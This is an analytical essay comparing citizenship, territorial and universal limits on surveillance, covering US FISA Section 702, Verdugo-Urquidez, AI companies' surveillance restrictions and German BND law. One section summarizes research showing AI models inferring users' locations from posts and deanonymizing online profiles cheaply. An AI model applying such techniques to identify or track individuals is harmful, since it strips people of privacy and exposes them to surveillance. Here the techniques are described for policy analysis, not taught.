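# Whom limits on AI surveillance protect: citizens, people on home soil, or everyone

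## Three ways of deciding who is protected from surveillance

In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "mass domestic surveillance". But its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Two weeks later Kristina Irion (2026), writing from Amsterdam, asked what such a limit means for the rest of the world in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*

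Limits on surveillance are much older than AI, and many of them specify whom they protect, such as "Americans", "U.S. persons", people on a country's soil, or everyone. They appear in statutes and court rulings, and more recently in AI companies' contracts and usage policies (public rules for what customers may do with a company's products). Two limits can sound alike and cover different people. "Domestic surveillance" can mean surveillance inside a state's own territory or surveillance of a state's own people, and the texts that use the phrase often leave unclear which is meant. The meaning determines whether a U.S. limit covers an American who has moved to Berlin.

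### Citizenship, territory, or everyone

A citizenship rule protects people because of their nationality or permanent legal status, wherever they are. A territorial rule protects people because they, or their communications, are inside a given country, whatever their nationality. A universal rule protects everyone, regardless of nationality or location.

Five hypothetical people show how much these rules can differ: an American in Ohio, an American living in Berlin, a German student on a visa in Boston, an undocumented worker in Texas, and a Kenyan journalist in Nairobi. Suppose the United States adopts each rule in its pure form to limit its own agencies.

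| | Citizenship rule | Territorial rule | Universal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| American living in Berlin | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| German student in Boston | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Undocumented worker in Texas | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Kenyan journalist in Nairobi | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

All three rules, if adopted by the United States, would protect the American in Ohio. A territorial rule would also protect the student and the worker but leave out the American in Berlin, whom a citizenship rule would cover instead. Only a universal American rule would protect the journalist. If Germany adopted the same rules, its citizenship rule would cover the student in Boston, and its territorial rule would cover the American in Berlin. A Kenyan citizenship or territorial rule would cover the journalist.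 But a country's limits on surveillance ordinarily bind its own agencies, so a Kenyan rule would do little to stop an American agency from reading the journalist's mail.

People easily confuse citizenship with territory as the basis for protection. Irion first describes US constitutional protection as distinguishing citizens from non-citizens. The next sentence describes it as covering "domestic communications" under the Fourth Amendment, which restrains government searches. The German student in Boston would be protected under the second description but not the first. Universal rules are based instead on the human right to privacy, which Irion finds in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Irion says successive US administrations have sidelined that right.

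Actual laws often mix the tests. The U.S. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA) defines "electronic surveillance" in four alternative ways. One definition combines status and place, covering cases where an agency intentionally targets a known U.S. person who is in the United States. For calls and messages that travel by wire, place is enough. The definition applies when at least one party is in the United States, no party has consented, and the agency intercepts the communication there, so a call by the undocumented worker in Texas counts as much as a call by the American in Ohio. For radio communications, the sender and all the intended recipients must be in the country. For other kinds of monitoring, the agency must install or use its device in the United States.

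Suppose the journalist in Nairobi phones a source in Ohio. If an American agency taps the call on a cable, the tap meets the wire definition if the cable is in the United States but not if it is in Kenya. The definition does not by itself determine whether the call is protected, because Section 702 of the same act, as Irion points out, authorizes the interception of communications of non-US persons abroad.

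### Who counts as a "U.S. person"

FISA defines a "United States person" as a citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder), an association with a substantial number of members who are citizens or permanent residents, or a company incorporated in the United States. It excludes groups and companies that are themselves foreign powers. Both Americans among the five qualify, including the one in Berlin. The student and the undocumented worker do not, though both live in the country. A limit that uses this definition is therefore a citizenship rule slightly widened to include permanent residents.

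Other parts of American law define "U.S. person" differently. A Treasury Department regulation, *31 C.F.R. § 592.312*, defines it as a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or "any person in the United States". This includes the student and the worker. A contract that protects "U.S. persons" without naming a statute may therefore leave it unclear whether two of the five are covered.

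The U.S. State Department's *Dual Nationality* quotes the immigration statute, which defines a U.S. national as either a citizen or a non-citizen who "owes permanent allegiance to the United States". The department says the only non-citizen nationals are people born in American Samoa or on Swains Island to parents who are not U.S. citizens. They are neither citizens nor aliens with green cards, so on a literal reading they fall outside FISA's definition of a U.S. person. Adding "and nationals" to a limit on surveillance, as OpenAI did in its 2026 Pentagon contract, closes that small gap but does not protect the student, the worker or the journalist.

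Export law uses the term "foreign person", which is roughly the opposite of the FISA term. UW Research's *Foreign Person*, a University of Washington guide to the federal rules, defines a foreign person as someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected immigration categories. Holders of study and work visas count as foreign persons, so the student in Boston is one even while in the United States.

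### The person watched, the customer and the seller

The restrictions discussed so far depend on the nationality of the person under surveillance. A restriction can also depend on the nationality of the customer who uses the tool, or on the country that sells it, and these three kinds of rule are easy to confuse.

Export controls are the clearest case of a rule that depends on who the customer is. They are laws that require permission to send a technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop "any foreign national", in the country or abroad, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within the country,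 according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented because it barred even foreigners living in the United States from using the models.

Applied to the five, the order barred the German student in Boston from using the models and left the American in Berlin free to use them. It restricted customers by citizenship but did not limit whom the remaining customers could watch. An American agency or company with access could have used the models to watch the student or the journalist in Nairobi without breaching the ban on foreign users. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on June 30, 2026, that Anthropic had no way to verify nationality in real time and so switched both models off for everyone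 for a while. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by that day.

Companies write their own rules about customers. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars businesses controlled from places such as China, even when they operate through subsidiaries elsewhere. The company argued that the governments of such places can compel businesses to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so surveillance is part of its reasoning. But the rule depends on who controls the customer. It would exclude a Chinese-owned firm that watches no one, and only some other rule would keep out an American-owned firm that watches many people.

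The seller's country also influences who is protected, though less formally. American companies write limits under American law and political pressure, and those limits tend to use the same categories of protected people. Privacy International, a London-based advocacy group, objects in *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* that the companies feel pressure to protect "American persons only" because they are American, though their customers are all over the world. Companies may then export these limits with their products. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* describes a programme, set up by executive order in July 2025, that promotes packages of American AI to allied countries and explicitly aims to spread American models of AI governance too. If a ministry in Berlin or Nairobi buys a system whose terms forbid "domestic surveillance", someone has to decide whether "domestic"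 refers to the buyer's country or the seller's.

### What AI changes

Surveillance law developed around the act of collecting information. The typical case is signals intelligence, which is the work of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* defines it as intelligence derived from the electronic signals and systems of foreign targets, such as communications systems, radars and weapons. Signals intelligence is one way of gathering foreign intelligence, which the U.S. Code's *§ 3003. Definitions* defines as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or about international terrorism. A foreign person's activities count even without any wrongdoing, so what the journalist in Nairobi is working on can qualify. FISA's definition is narrower and includes a citizenship test. Information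 about a foreign power need only "relate to" American defence or foreign affairs, but information about a U.S. person must be "necessary to" them.

"Mass surveillance" has no such definition. In ordinary use it means monitoring many people without individual suspicion. Writing in *The Situation*, a column in the national security publication *Lawfare*, Wittes (2026) notes that the term has no technical meaning in American surveillance law and covers both legal and illegal practices. For example, using cameras to match every visitor to the Pentagon against images of known terrorists is legal mass surveillance, while targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal".

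AI matters most after data has been collected. Governments already hold large stores of personal data, and they can buy more. Amodei gave the example that American agencies may buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can then combine these scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of "any person's life". Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, adds that governments also hold data from incidental collection, which occurs when an agency targeting someone unprotected picks up the communications of protected people. There are few legal limits on any of this. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* found little in federal law to restrict what the government does with data it can buy, although a former Pentagon official told the outlet that the department's own policies were sufficient.

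Such uses were once limited largely by the cost of labour. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that much of what protects people from intelligence targeting is "not secrecy so much as cost". The data was available, but somebody had to read and compare it. In one of the company's tests, models estimated where each of about 1,700 anonymized Twitter users lived from only a week of their public posts. The best model's median error was about 20 kilometres, compared with more than 700 for always guessing New York. That is usually accurate enough to identify a metropolitan area but far too imprecise to find an address, and the posts came from a 2010 collection skewed towards New York.

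Identifying people has also become cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work out who was behind online profiles after the researchers had removed names and other direct identifiers. The agents often succeeded, for between one and four dollars a profile, at work that could take a human investigator hours. Most of the test profiles belonged to people who had openly linked their real identities elsewhere, so the success rate would probably be lower for people seriously in hiding. This makes the price more informative than the success rate. Lermen and colleagues stress that the models pick up the same clues a skilled investigator would, but much more cheaply.

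Surveillance needed expensive labour, which protected the journalist in Nairobi in the same way as the American in Ohio. This worked roughly like an unwritten universal rule, though it was never reliable for people whom a government badly wanted to find. As that protection weakens, more depends on the written limits, and many of those cover only some of the five.

Written limits that depend on nationality or place also require someone to establish that nationality or place. A purchased location history may not record a person's nationality, and a model analysing it may have no way to determine it. Amodei, quoted by Privacy International, made this point about technical safeguards, saying that a model has no information about where its data came from and so cannot distinguish American domestic data from foreign data. A universal rule does not require this sorting, but it depends much more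 on how it describes the forbidden conduct. A ban on watching anyone at all would prevent a government from gathering foreign intelligence, so the rule has to specify which surveillance it forbids. The phrase usually used for this, "mass surveillance", has no legal definition.

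## United States signals intelligence law: who may be targeted without a warrant

Section 702 of FISA lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' calls, emails and messages from American companies without a warrant for each person. Congress enacted the section in 2008 and let it expire on June 12, 2026, but collection has continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a court approved the programme for another year in March 2026, and the repeal left existing approvals in force. The rules of Section 702 will therefore continue to determine whom the agencies may target until March 2027, even if Congress does nothing.

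### How the programme works

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, submit certifications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges whose orders are classified. Each certification describes a category of foreign intelligence that the government wants to collect. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Director's office (ODNI) lists the four categories the court has approved so far: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the international drug trade.

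The certifications come with three sets of procedures, which govern how agencies choose targets, what they may keep and share (lawyers call this minimization), and how they search what they have collected. The judges check the procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, but they do not approve the targets. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the court authorizes the surveillance as a programme, for up to a year at a time.

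Although the Section 702 programme may target only foreigners, the court refused one certification in 2025 over information about Americans. It rejected the first version of the drug certification in February because the judges wanted the NSA and the CIA to add FISA's stricter "necessary" test for information about U.S. persons to their procedures. The government did so, and the court approved the new version in April.

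With the court's approval, the government can order companies to hand over communications. These orders have long applied to phone carriers, email services and cloud providers. In 2024 Congress extended them to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for places that are mainly hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on surveillance, said in testimony the change added "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations.

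The NSA and the FBI then choose "selectors", such as phone numbers and email addresses. For each one, the agency must write down the facts that lead it to think the user is a non-U.S. person outside the United States who is likely to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. Justice Department lawyers review every NSA choice afterwards. If the NSA has targeted a foreigner without enough reason to expect foreign intelligence, the government must report the mistake to the court and Congress.

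That gives foreigners only limited protection, because a target need not have done anything wrong. In a Brennan Center explainer that a senator had printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Hannah James and Goitein give the example of a foreign journalist in London with sources in the British government. An agency could target the journalist if it expected those sources to pass on something relevant to American relations with Britain. The journalist in Nairobi could become a target in the same way.

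ODNI estimates that the Section 702 programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023, a rise of 30 percent in two years. The figure may somewhat overstate the number of targets, because ODNI counts every phone number or address separately until it can link several of them to one user. But it greatly understates how many people the programme affects, because the agencies also receive messages from people who write to a target. ODNI stresses that the law does not permit bulk collection and that somebody must choose each target individually, so Section 702 does not fit neatly into the ordinary idea of mass surveillance. However, the agencies need not suspect a target of anything.

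### Either tie to the United States is enough

Section 702, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, permits agencies to target people "reasonably believed to be located outside the United States". They may not intentionally target "any person" they know to be in the United States, which is a territorial rule, or a U.S. person they reasonably believe to be abroad, which is a citizenship rule. A person with either tie to the country therefore may not be targeted.

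| | Tie to the United States | May an agency target them under Section 702? |
|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio | Status and place | No |
| American living in Berlin | Status | No |
| German student in Boston | Place | No, while in the country |
| Undocumented worker in Texas | Place | No, while in the country |
| Kenyan journalist in Nairobi | None | Yes, if the agency expects foreign intelligence |

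The student is protected only while in Boston. If the student flies home to Germany for the summer, an agency that reasonably believes the student is there may add the student's email address to its selectors, provided it expects to obtain foreign intelligence. The agency may not do this to the American in Berlin, wherever the American travels.

Two other limits make it harder to get around the territorial rule. Agencies may not target someone abroad to monitor a particular, known person in the United States. They also may not intentionally collect a message when they know the sender and all the intended recipients are in the country. Neither limit depends on nationality, so both protect the undocumented worker in Texas as fully as the American in Ohio.

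To target somebody inside the country, the government ordinarily needs an individual order under Title I, an older part of FISA. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. ODNI counted 606 targets under such orders in 2025, including orders for searches and for Americans abroad, and 557 of them were non-U.S. persons. Section 702 had more than 570 times as many targets.

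Until June 2026 the American in Berlin had a similar protection. Title 50 of the U.S. Code barred every intelligence agency from targeting a U.S. person abroad for foreign intelligence without an order from the surveillance court, if the agency would have needed a warrant to do the same thing at home for law enforcement. The judge had to find probable cause that the person was a foreign power or worked for one. The rule applied even to operations entirely overseas. But it was part of Title VII of FISA, and the clause that repealed Section 702 repealed all of Title VII. Section 702's own ban on targeting Americans continues for as long as the March approval runs. But if an agency began a new operation against the American from a site in Germany, it appears that the statute would no longer require a judge's order, which would leave the Constitution and the executive branch's own rules. This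 gap looks like a side effect of a dispute over something else.

### Collection abroad and the Fourth Amendment

An American tap on a cable in Kenya falls outside FISA's definition of wire surveillance. Agencies can rely on Executive Order 12333 for collection that FISA does not cover, and ODNI lists the order alongside FISA as a source of legal authority. Section 702 requires a yearly review by the surveillance court, but this requirement does not extend to the order. ODNI's figure of 349,823 also excludes people whom the agencies watch only under the order.

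A presidential order may also be the fallback if Section 702 ends for good. A few days before it expired, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the Congressional Research Service, they wanted the agencies to look for other ways of collecting intelligence on the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

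The Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection from warrantless surveillance. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990). American drug agents believed that Rene Martin Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen, was a leader of a smuggling organization. While he was in a California jail, they searched his homes in Mexico with the Mexican police's permission but without a warrant. He argued that the Fourth Amendment barred the use of what they found. The Court held that the amendment does not apply when American agents search property abroad that belongs to a foreigner who does not live in the United States.

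Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion starts from the wording of the Fourth Amendment, which protects "the people", whereas the Fifth refers to a "person" and the Sixth to "the accused". Rehnquist took "the people" to mean those who belong to the national community or have developed "sufficient connection" with the country, although he conceded that the wording was not conclusive. He also argued from history that the founders wanted to protect Americans from their own government, and that nobody at the time suggested the amendment would protect foreigners overseas. The United States had used its armed forces abroad more than 200 times, and he worried that foreigners might sue over military operations if the amendment protected them there. He added that an American warrant would have no legal effect in Mexico.

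Four justices joined that opinion, but one of them, Anthony Kennedy, wrote separately that he could put no weight on the phrase "the people", which he thought may simply underline the importance of the right. His own reasons were practical. Mexico had no judges who could issue an American warrant, ideas of privacy differ from country to country, and American agents must cooperate with foreign officials. Those reasons apply much better to the search of a house in Mexico than to Section 702, where an American company holds the messages and the surveillance court is also in the United States. Rehnquist's argument from membership applies more easily to Section 702, but the Court was ruling on papers in a Mexican house and did not have to consider a foreigner's messages on an American server.

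William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, dissented. He pointed out that the United States increasingly prosecutes foreigners under its drug, antitrust and securities laws for what they do in their own countries. If they must obey American law there, he argued, American investigators should obey the Fourth Amendment when they pursue them there. He answered Rehnquist's reading of the text: "'The people' are 'the governed.'" This reply is strong in a criminal case but weaker for foreign intelligence, because an agency that reads the Nairobi journalist's mail may not intend to apply any American law to the journalist. German and European judges have since faced the same question about foreigners abroad.

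The ruling also leaves it unclear whether the Fourth Amendment protects the undocumented worker in Texas. Rehnquist noted that the Court had earlier assumed that people in the country illegally have Fourth Amendment rights but had never decided the point. John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the result, would have protected foreigners "lawfully present" in the country. That would cover the student, but Stevens did not address people in the worker's position. For the worker, Section 702 is a safer protection than the constitutional case law because it clearly bars targeting "any person" in the United States.

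Rehnquist concluded that any limits on such searches abroad would have to come from the political branches, through "diplomatic understanding, treaty, or legislation".

### Americans in the results

If the journalist in Nairobi is a target and phones the source in Ohio, the agency gets both sides of the call. Section 702 allows this "incidental collection" because the source is not the target. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, stresses in a fact sheet that information on a U.S. person enters the system only when a target is talking to, or about, that person. With some 350,000 targets, that still includes a lot of Americans. Senator Durbin, the Democratic whip, told the Senate in April 2026 that the agencies sweep up "millions—potentially billions" of innocent American communications, a range so wide that it suggests nobody outside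 the government has a good count.

The agencies store what they collect and search it later. With few exceptions, every search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, whoever it concerns. Before searching for a U.S. person, an FBI employee must also write a justification and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days. Intelligence reports generally mask Americans by replacing their names with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", unless the reader needs the identity to understand the report. A report on the call to Ohio could name the journalist while masking the source.

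Being a U.S. person or being in the United States is enough to stop an agency from targeting someone, but after collection, the extra rules on searching and masking depend only on whether someone is a U.S. person. If the journalist phones the German student in Boston instead, the call still goes into the database, even though the student is not a target. Once the agency knows that the student is not a U.S. person, the extra rules do not apply to the student. When the agency does not know someone's status, it applies a presumption, which may be that the person is a U.S. person. Section 702 also let agencies search the data to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, so the student's messages could have come up in a search before the student reached Boston.

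It is hard to say how often the agencies search for Americans. ODNI reports that the FBI used 7,413 search terms for U.S. persons in the year to November 2025, compared with 5,518 the year before and 57,094 the year before that. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used another 7,724 terms that could retrieve the contents of messages. The NSA also ran 8,328 searches of metadata, meaning information about communications other than their contents. Durbin said the administration had made more than 23,000 warrantless searches of Americans' "private phone calls, texts, and emails" in a year. His figure matches the sum of 7,413, 7,724 and 8,328, but that sum mixes search terms with individual searches, and more than a third of it is metadata searches.

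The true total may nonetheless be higher. James and Goitein write that in 2024 Justice Department overseers found FBI staff using a filtering tool that retrieved Americans' communications without logging a search. The surveillance court found in March 2026 that the problem was continuing. According to press reports of its classified ruling, it also found the problem at other agencies. If so, part of the steep fall since 2023 could come from searches going unrecorded.

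### The fight over renewal in 2026

Congress debated whether an agency should need a judge's approval before it reads an American's messages in the Section 702 data. Supporters of a warrant cited past abuses, such as FBI searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a political campaign, and searches by NSA staff for women on dating apps. In December 2024 a federal district judge held that such searches require a warrant or a recognized exception, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on them.

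Opponents of a warrant rule answered that the government already holds the data lawfully. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that it would be a mistake to demand a separate warrant for "information we already collected for intelligence purposes", as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Intelligence officials said that such a rule would weaken the programme and endanger national security. The bills partly address these objections by exempting emergencies, searches made with the person's consent and searches to identify the targets of a cyberattack. An agency could also check whether an American appears in the data, and would need a judge's approval only to read the contents.

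Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. After Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and an 18-month one, Congress extended it to April 30. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement. The bill would have required a lawyer's approval before targeted reviews of Americans' information and a written justification to ODNI for each search, with up to five years in prison for intentional misuse. But House leaders had attached a ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. On April 30 both chambers passed a 45-day extension, the House by 261 votes to 111. Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's best-known critic, backed it in return for a promise from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee to press for publication of the March court ruling within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension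 after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

The June deadline passed without a deal. Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Pulte, a mortgage official, held the post only briefly. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the collapse in Democratic support did not last. The promised court ruling was still secret in early December.

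Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections and will take over in January. Supporters of the programme want to renew it before then, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes openly said they want to act early because "it's going to be a very different 702" if the next Congress writes it. On November 12 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to oppose attaching it to the defence bill. They asked for a warrant rule and for Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. Negotiators had not reached an agreement by November 18, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026),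 and the present approval expires on March 17, 2027.

Both sides were arguing mainly about Americans. Durbin spoke of "the privacy, potentially, of every American family", and Himes's fact sheet defends the programme by describing its rules for U.S. persons. The worry that AI will make the stored data easier to analyse, which Nextgov mentions, also came up in a debate about domestic surveillance. Durbin raised one issue that affects foreigners when he promised an amendment to keep Section 702 out of the administration's deportation campaign. But the warrant requirement he and others propose would depend on citizenship, and as anoni.net points out, an agency could still search for a user outside the United States without a warrant.

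The journalist in Nairobi might be affected more if all the bills fail than if the reformers succeed. If nothing replaces Section 702 after March, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A reporter with well-placed sources would usually not meet that standard. This would protect the journalist only from surveillance that FISA covers, and the agencies could still tap the cable in Kenya under Executive Order 12333.

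### Safeguards regardless of nationality

One American rule applies to everyone, including all five people. According to ODNI's summary, Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in October 2022, requires agencies to protect personal information in signals intelligence "regardless of nationality or residency". It built on an earlier presidential directive and adds to the requirements of the statute and the surveillance court. The order restricts how agencies carry out signals intelligence but lets them target foreigners, so the journalist can be a lawful target and still have a claim to its safeguards.

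The order also set up a process for reviewing complaints and providing a remedy. ODNI describes it as binding and independent, but only individuals in "qualifying countries" can use it. The journalist in Nairobi therefore has the same safeguards as a person in a qualifying country, but can complain through this process only if Kenya is one too. Because the safeguards come from a president's order, a later president can withdraw them without asking Congress.

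These protections also depend heavily on who checks the intelligence agencies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in September 2025 that the agencies had updated their policies and procedures to comply with the order. That finding covers rules and training more than analysts' behavior. The administration has fired all three Democratic appointees on the five-member board, according to James and Goitein, who argue that this undermines its effectiveness and independence. The administration has also closed the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which the bureau created in 2020 to improve compliance with Section 702. Neither Congress nor the surveillance court audits the searches itself, so both rely on what the agencies report.

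## Germany and the European Court of Human Rights: rights for foreigners abroad

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) that the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects foreigners in other countries when the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) intercepts their communications. *Verdugo-Urquidez* had reached the opposite answer to much the same question thirty years earlier. But the German court also required parliament to protect Germans more strongly than foreigners.

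### Who sued, and over what

The BND had long intercepted foreigners' communications without a specific statute. Parliament provided one in December 2016, in response to what its ongoing inquiry into the NSA's activities had found. Reporters sans frontières, the press freedom organization, and seven individuals then challenged the new law. Most of the complainants were journalists who covered human rights violations in war zones and authoritarian states, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct surveillance* (2020). They did not have to prove that the BND had read their messages, because the court accepted that people who cannot find out about secret surveillance may challenge the law that permits it.

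The case concerned "strategic" surveillance, which starts with a stream of traffic rather than a suspect. The BND took whole data flows from cables and satellites, and software sorted them. A filter was meant to remove everything involving a German citizen or a person in Germany, using clues such as German internet domains and a list of known numbers and addresses. The government told the court that the filter could match IP addresses to a country with 98 percent certainty, but nobody knew how many German communications it missed.

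The BND could keep all the remaining traffic data (who contacted whom and when) for six months. It stored the contents of a message only if the message matched a search term. About 90 percent of the terms were identifiers such as email addresses, so the BND could single out individuals, and about 5 percent targeted people who might later face action. On average, about 260 communications a day reached the BND's specialist departments. Thorsten Wetzling of interface, a think tank that works on intelligence oversight, says that in 2020 the BND was collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at a single exchange, DE-CIX. The two figures count different things, but the difference in scale is why the judges worried about the collection itself as well as about what BND staff finally read.

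### Why the constitution binds German agencies abroad

The government argued that the complainants could not invoke the Basic Law. The judges began with Article 1(3), which makes fundamental rights binding on the legislature, the executive and the courts and mentions no territorial limit. They conceded that the drafters of 1949 never discussed whether rights would apply abroad. Rehnquist had treated a similar silence as a reason to deny foreigners protection, but the German judges refused to read in an unwritten exception. In their view the drafters, reacting to Nazi rule, wanted rights to protect people whenever the German state acts, "irrespective of where and towards whom it does so".

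The Basic Law also reserves some rights for Germans and grants others to everyone. The judges connected the rights granted to everyone with the universal human rights that Article 1(2) acknowledges, and saw no reason why rights people hold as human beings should end at the border.

Rehnquist and Kennedy had worried about practical matters, such as an American warrant having no legal effect in Mexico. The German judges' answer to that kind of objection was that a constitutional right restrains only German officials. Requiring the BND to have a German statute and German oversight before it reads a Kenyan's email imposes nothing on Kenya, which remains free to forbid the operation under its own law. This reasoning works well for surveillance, where the state only has to hold back or follow a procedure. It would work less well for rights that oblige a state to provide something, so the judges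 decided only that the rights at issue apply abroad as protections against interference. They added that the strength of protection can differ there.

Foreigners abroad gained two rights: the privacy of telecommunications under Article 10(1) and, for journalists among them, the freedom of the press under Article 5(1). These are personal rights that the holder can enforce in court. The 2016 law failed on a point of form, because the Basic Law requires a statute that restricts a fundamental right to name that right. Parliament had named none because it assumed that foreigners abroad had no such rights. The judges considered this more than a technicality, since a legislature that thinks nobody's rights are at stake never has to defend the restriction in public.

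### What the court still allowed

The judges accepted that the BND may keep searching foreign communications without suspecting anyone, a power they would not allow for communications within Germany. They reasoned that Germany has few other ways to learn what happens in states that hide information from it, that the government needs this knowledge for its foreign policy, and that foreign partners commonly have the same powers and expect something in return. It also mattered that the BND had no police powers and so could not arrest anyone.

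In exchange, the judges required Parliament to limit the volume of data and the area covered, define the purposes, and make the BND delete what it did not need. The BND could no longer target lawyers or journalists merely because their messages might be useful. Before giving data to another country, it had to check that the recipient would respect the rule of law and consider any sign of danger to the person concerned. A court-like body had to approve the key steps. On paper, this protects the journalist in Nairobi better than Section 702, under which having useful sources can be reason enough to become a target. The large exception is that Parliament could drop the extra rules for targeting individuals when the BND gathers political information solely for the government and, in principle, passes it to nobody else.

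German citizens are better protected. The judges ruled that the BND may not target them through strategic surveillance, wherever they live, and needs an individual order that meets much stricter conditions. The German student in Boston keeps this protection, as does a German who emigrated decades ago. The judges said that Article 10 protects Germans and foreigners equally, but that surveillance is generally a more serious intrusion for Germans because German authorities can reach them more easily. Germans abroad need German passports, and most will return to Germany more often than foreigners will visit.

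That reasoning is plausible for the student but weak for the emigrant, and it covers only what Germany might do to somebody. A reporter in an authoritarian state may have far more to fear from a file that reaches the local police than a German in Boston has from the German government. The duty to assess risks before sharing data partly addresses this problem, if the BND recognizes the danger.

### The amended law and its successors

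Parliament passed a new BND Act in 2021, which took effect in January 2022. The act created the Independent Control Council, in which six experienced federal judges review surveillance measures, normally before they begin, while a separate staff checks the BND's wider practice. It also capped collection at 30 percent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, a limit so high that it can hardly restrict anything.

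The act sorts people into three groups. The BND may not use strategic foreign surveillance against German citizens or people in Germany, so the American in Berlin has the same protection from it as a German. The agency may target EU citizens outside Germany for fewer purposes than other foreigners. Everyone else, including the journalist in Nairobi and the American in Ohio, receives the general safeguards. The separate treatment of EU citizens goes back to the 2016 law. The draft published by Reporter ohne Grenzen (2016), the German section of Reporters sans frontières, already had a separate rule for search terms aimed at them. Some complainants had argued that EU citizens deserved the same protection as Germans. The judges left this open in 2020 because it depended on unsettled questions of EU law.

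In October 2024 the court ruled on surveillance again, this time of communications between Germany and other countries. Its decision, *Strategische Inland-Ausland-Fernmeldeüberwachung durch den BND im Bereich der Cybergefahren teilweise verfassungswidrig* (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024), found the BND's power to search this traffic for cyber threats partly unconstitutional. Among other defects, the law's ban on search terms that intrude on the core of private life, such as intimate conversations, did not cover foreigners abroad. The court therefore tolerates unequal treatment in deciding whom the BND may target, but not in protecting the part of privacy closest to human dignity. Parliament had until the end of 2026 to replace the power.

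It did so as part of a much larger reform, which the Bundestag passed on November 13, 2026, by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* (Martin, 2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the country's spy laws since the war. The BND may now disable servers run by hostile state-backed hackers and sabotage adversaries' supply chains. The 2020 judgment excused suspicionless surveillance partly because the BND had, in principle, no operational powers of its own, so the new powers weaken part of that judgment's reasoning. The complainants' side could argue this in a new case, although the government would answer that the council must approve the most serious measures.

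According to *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026), the government's reform bill also allowed the BND to keep strategic surveillance data for a short time for "cold-start" analysis and created legal bases for AI and automation. Reporter ohne Grenzen objected that the draft let the BND store the contents of messages for six months, weakened the protection of journalists' sources and dropped limits that had applied to communications between Germany and other countries. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so some of these criticisms may not apply to the final law.

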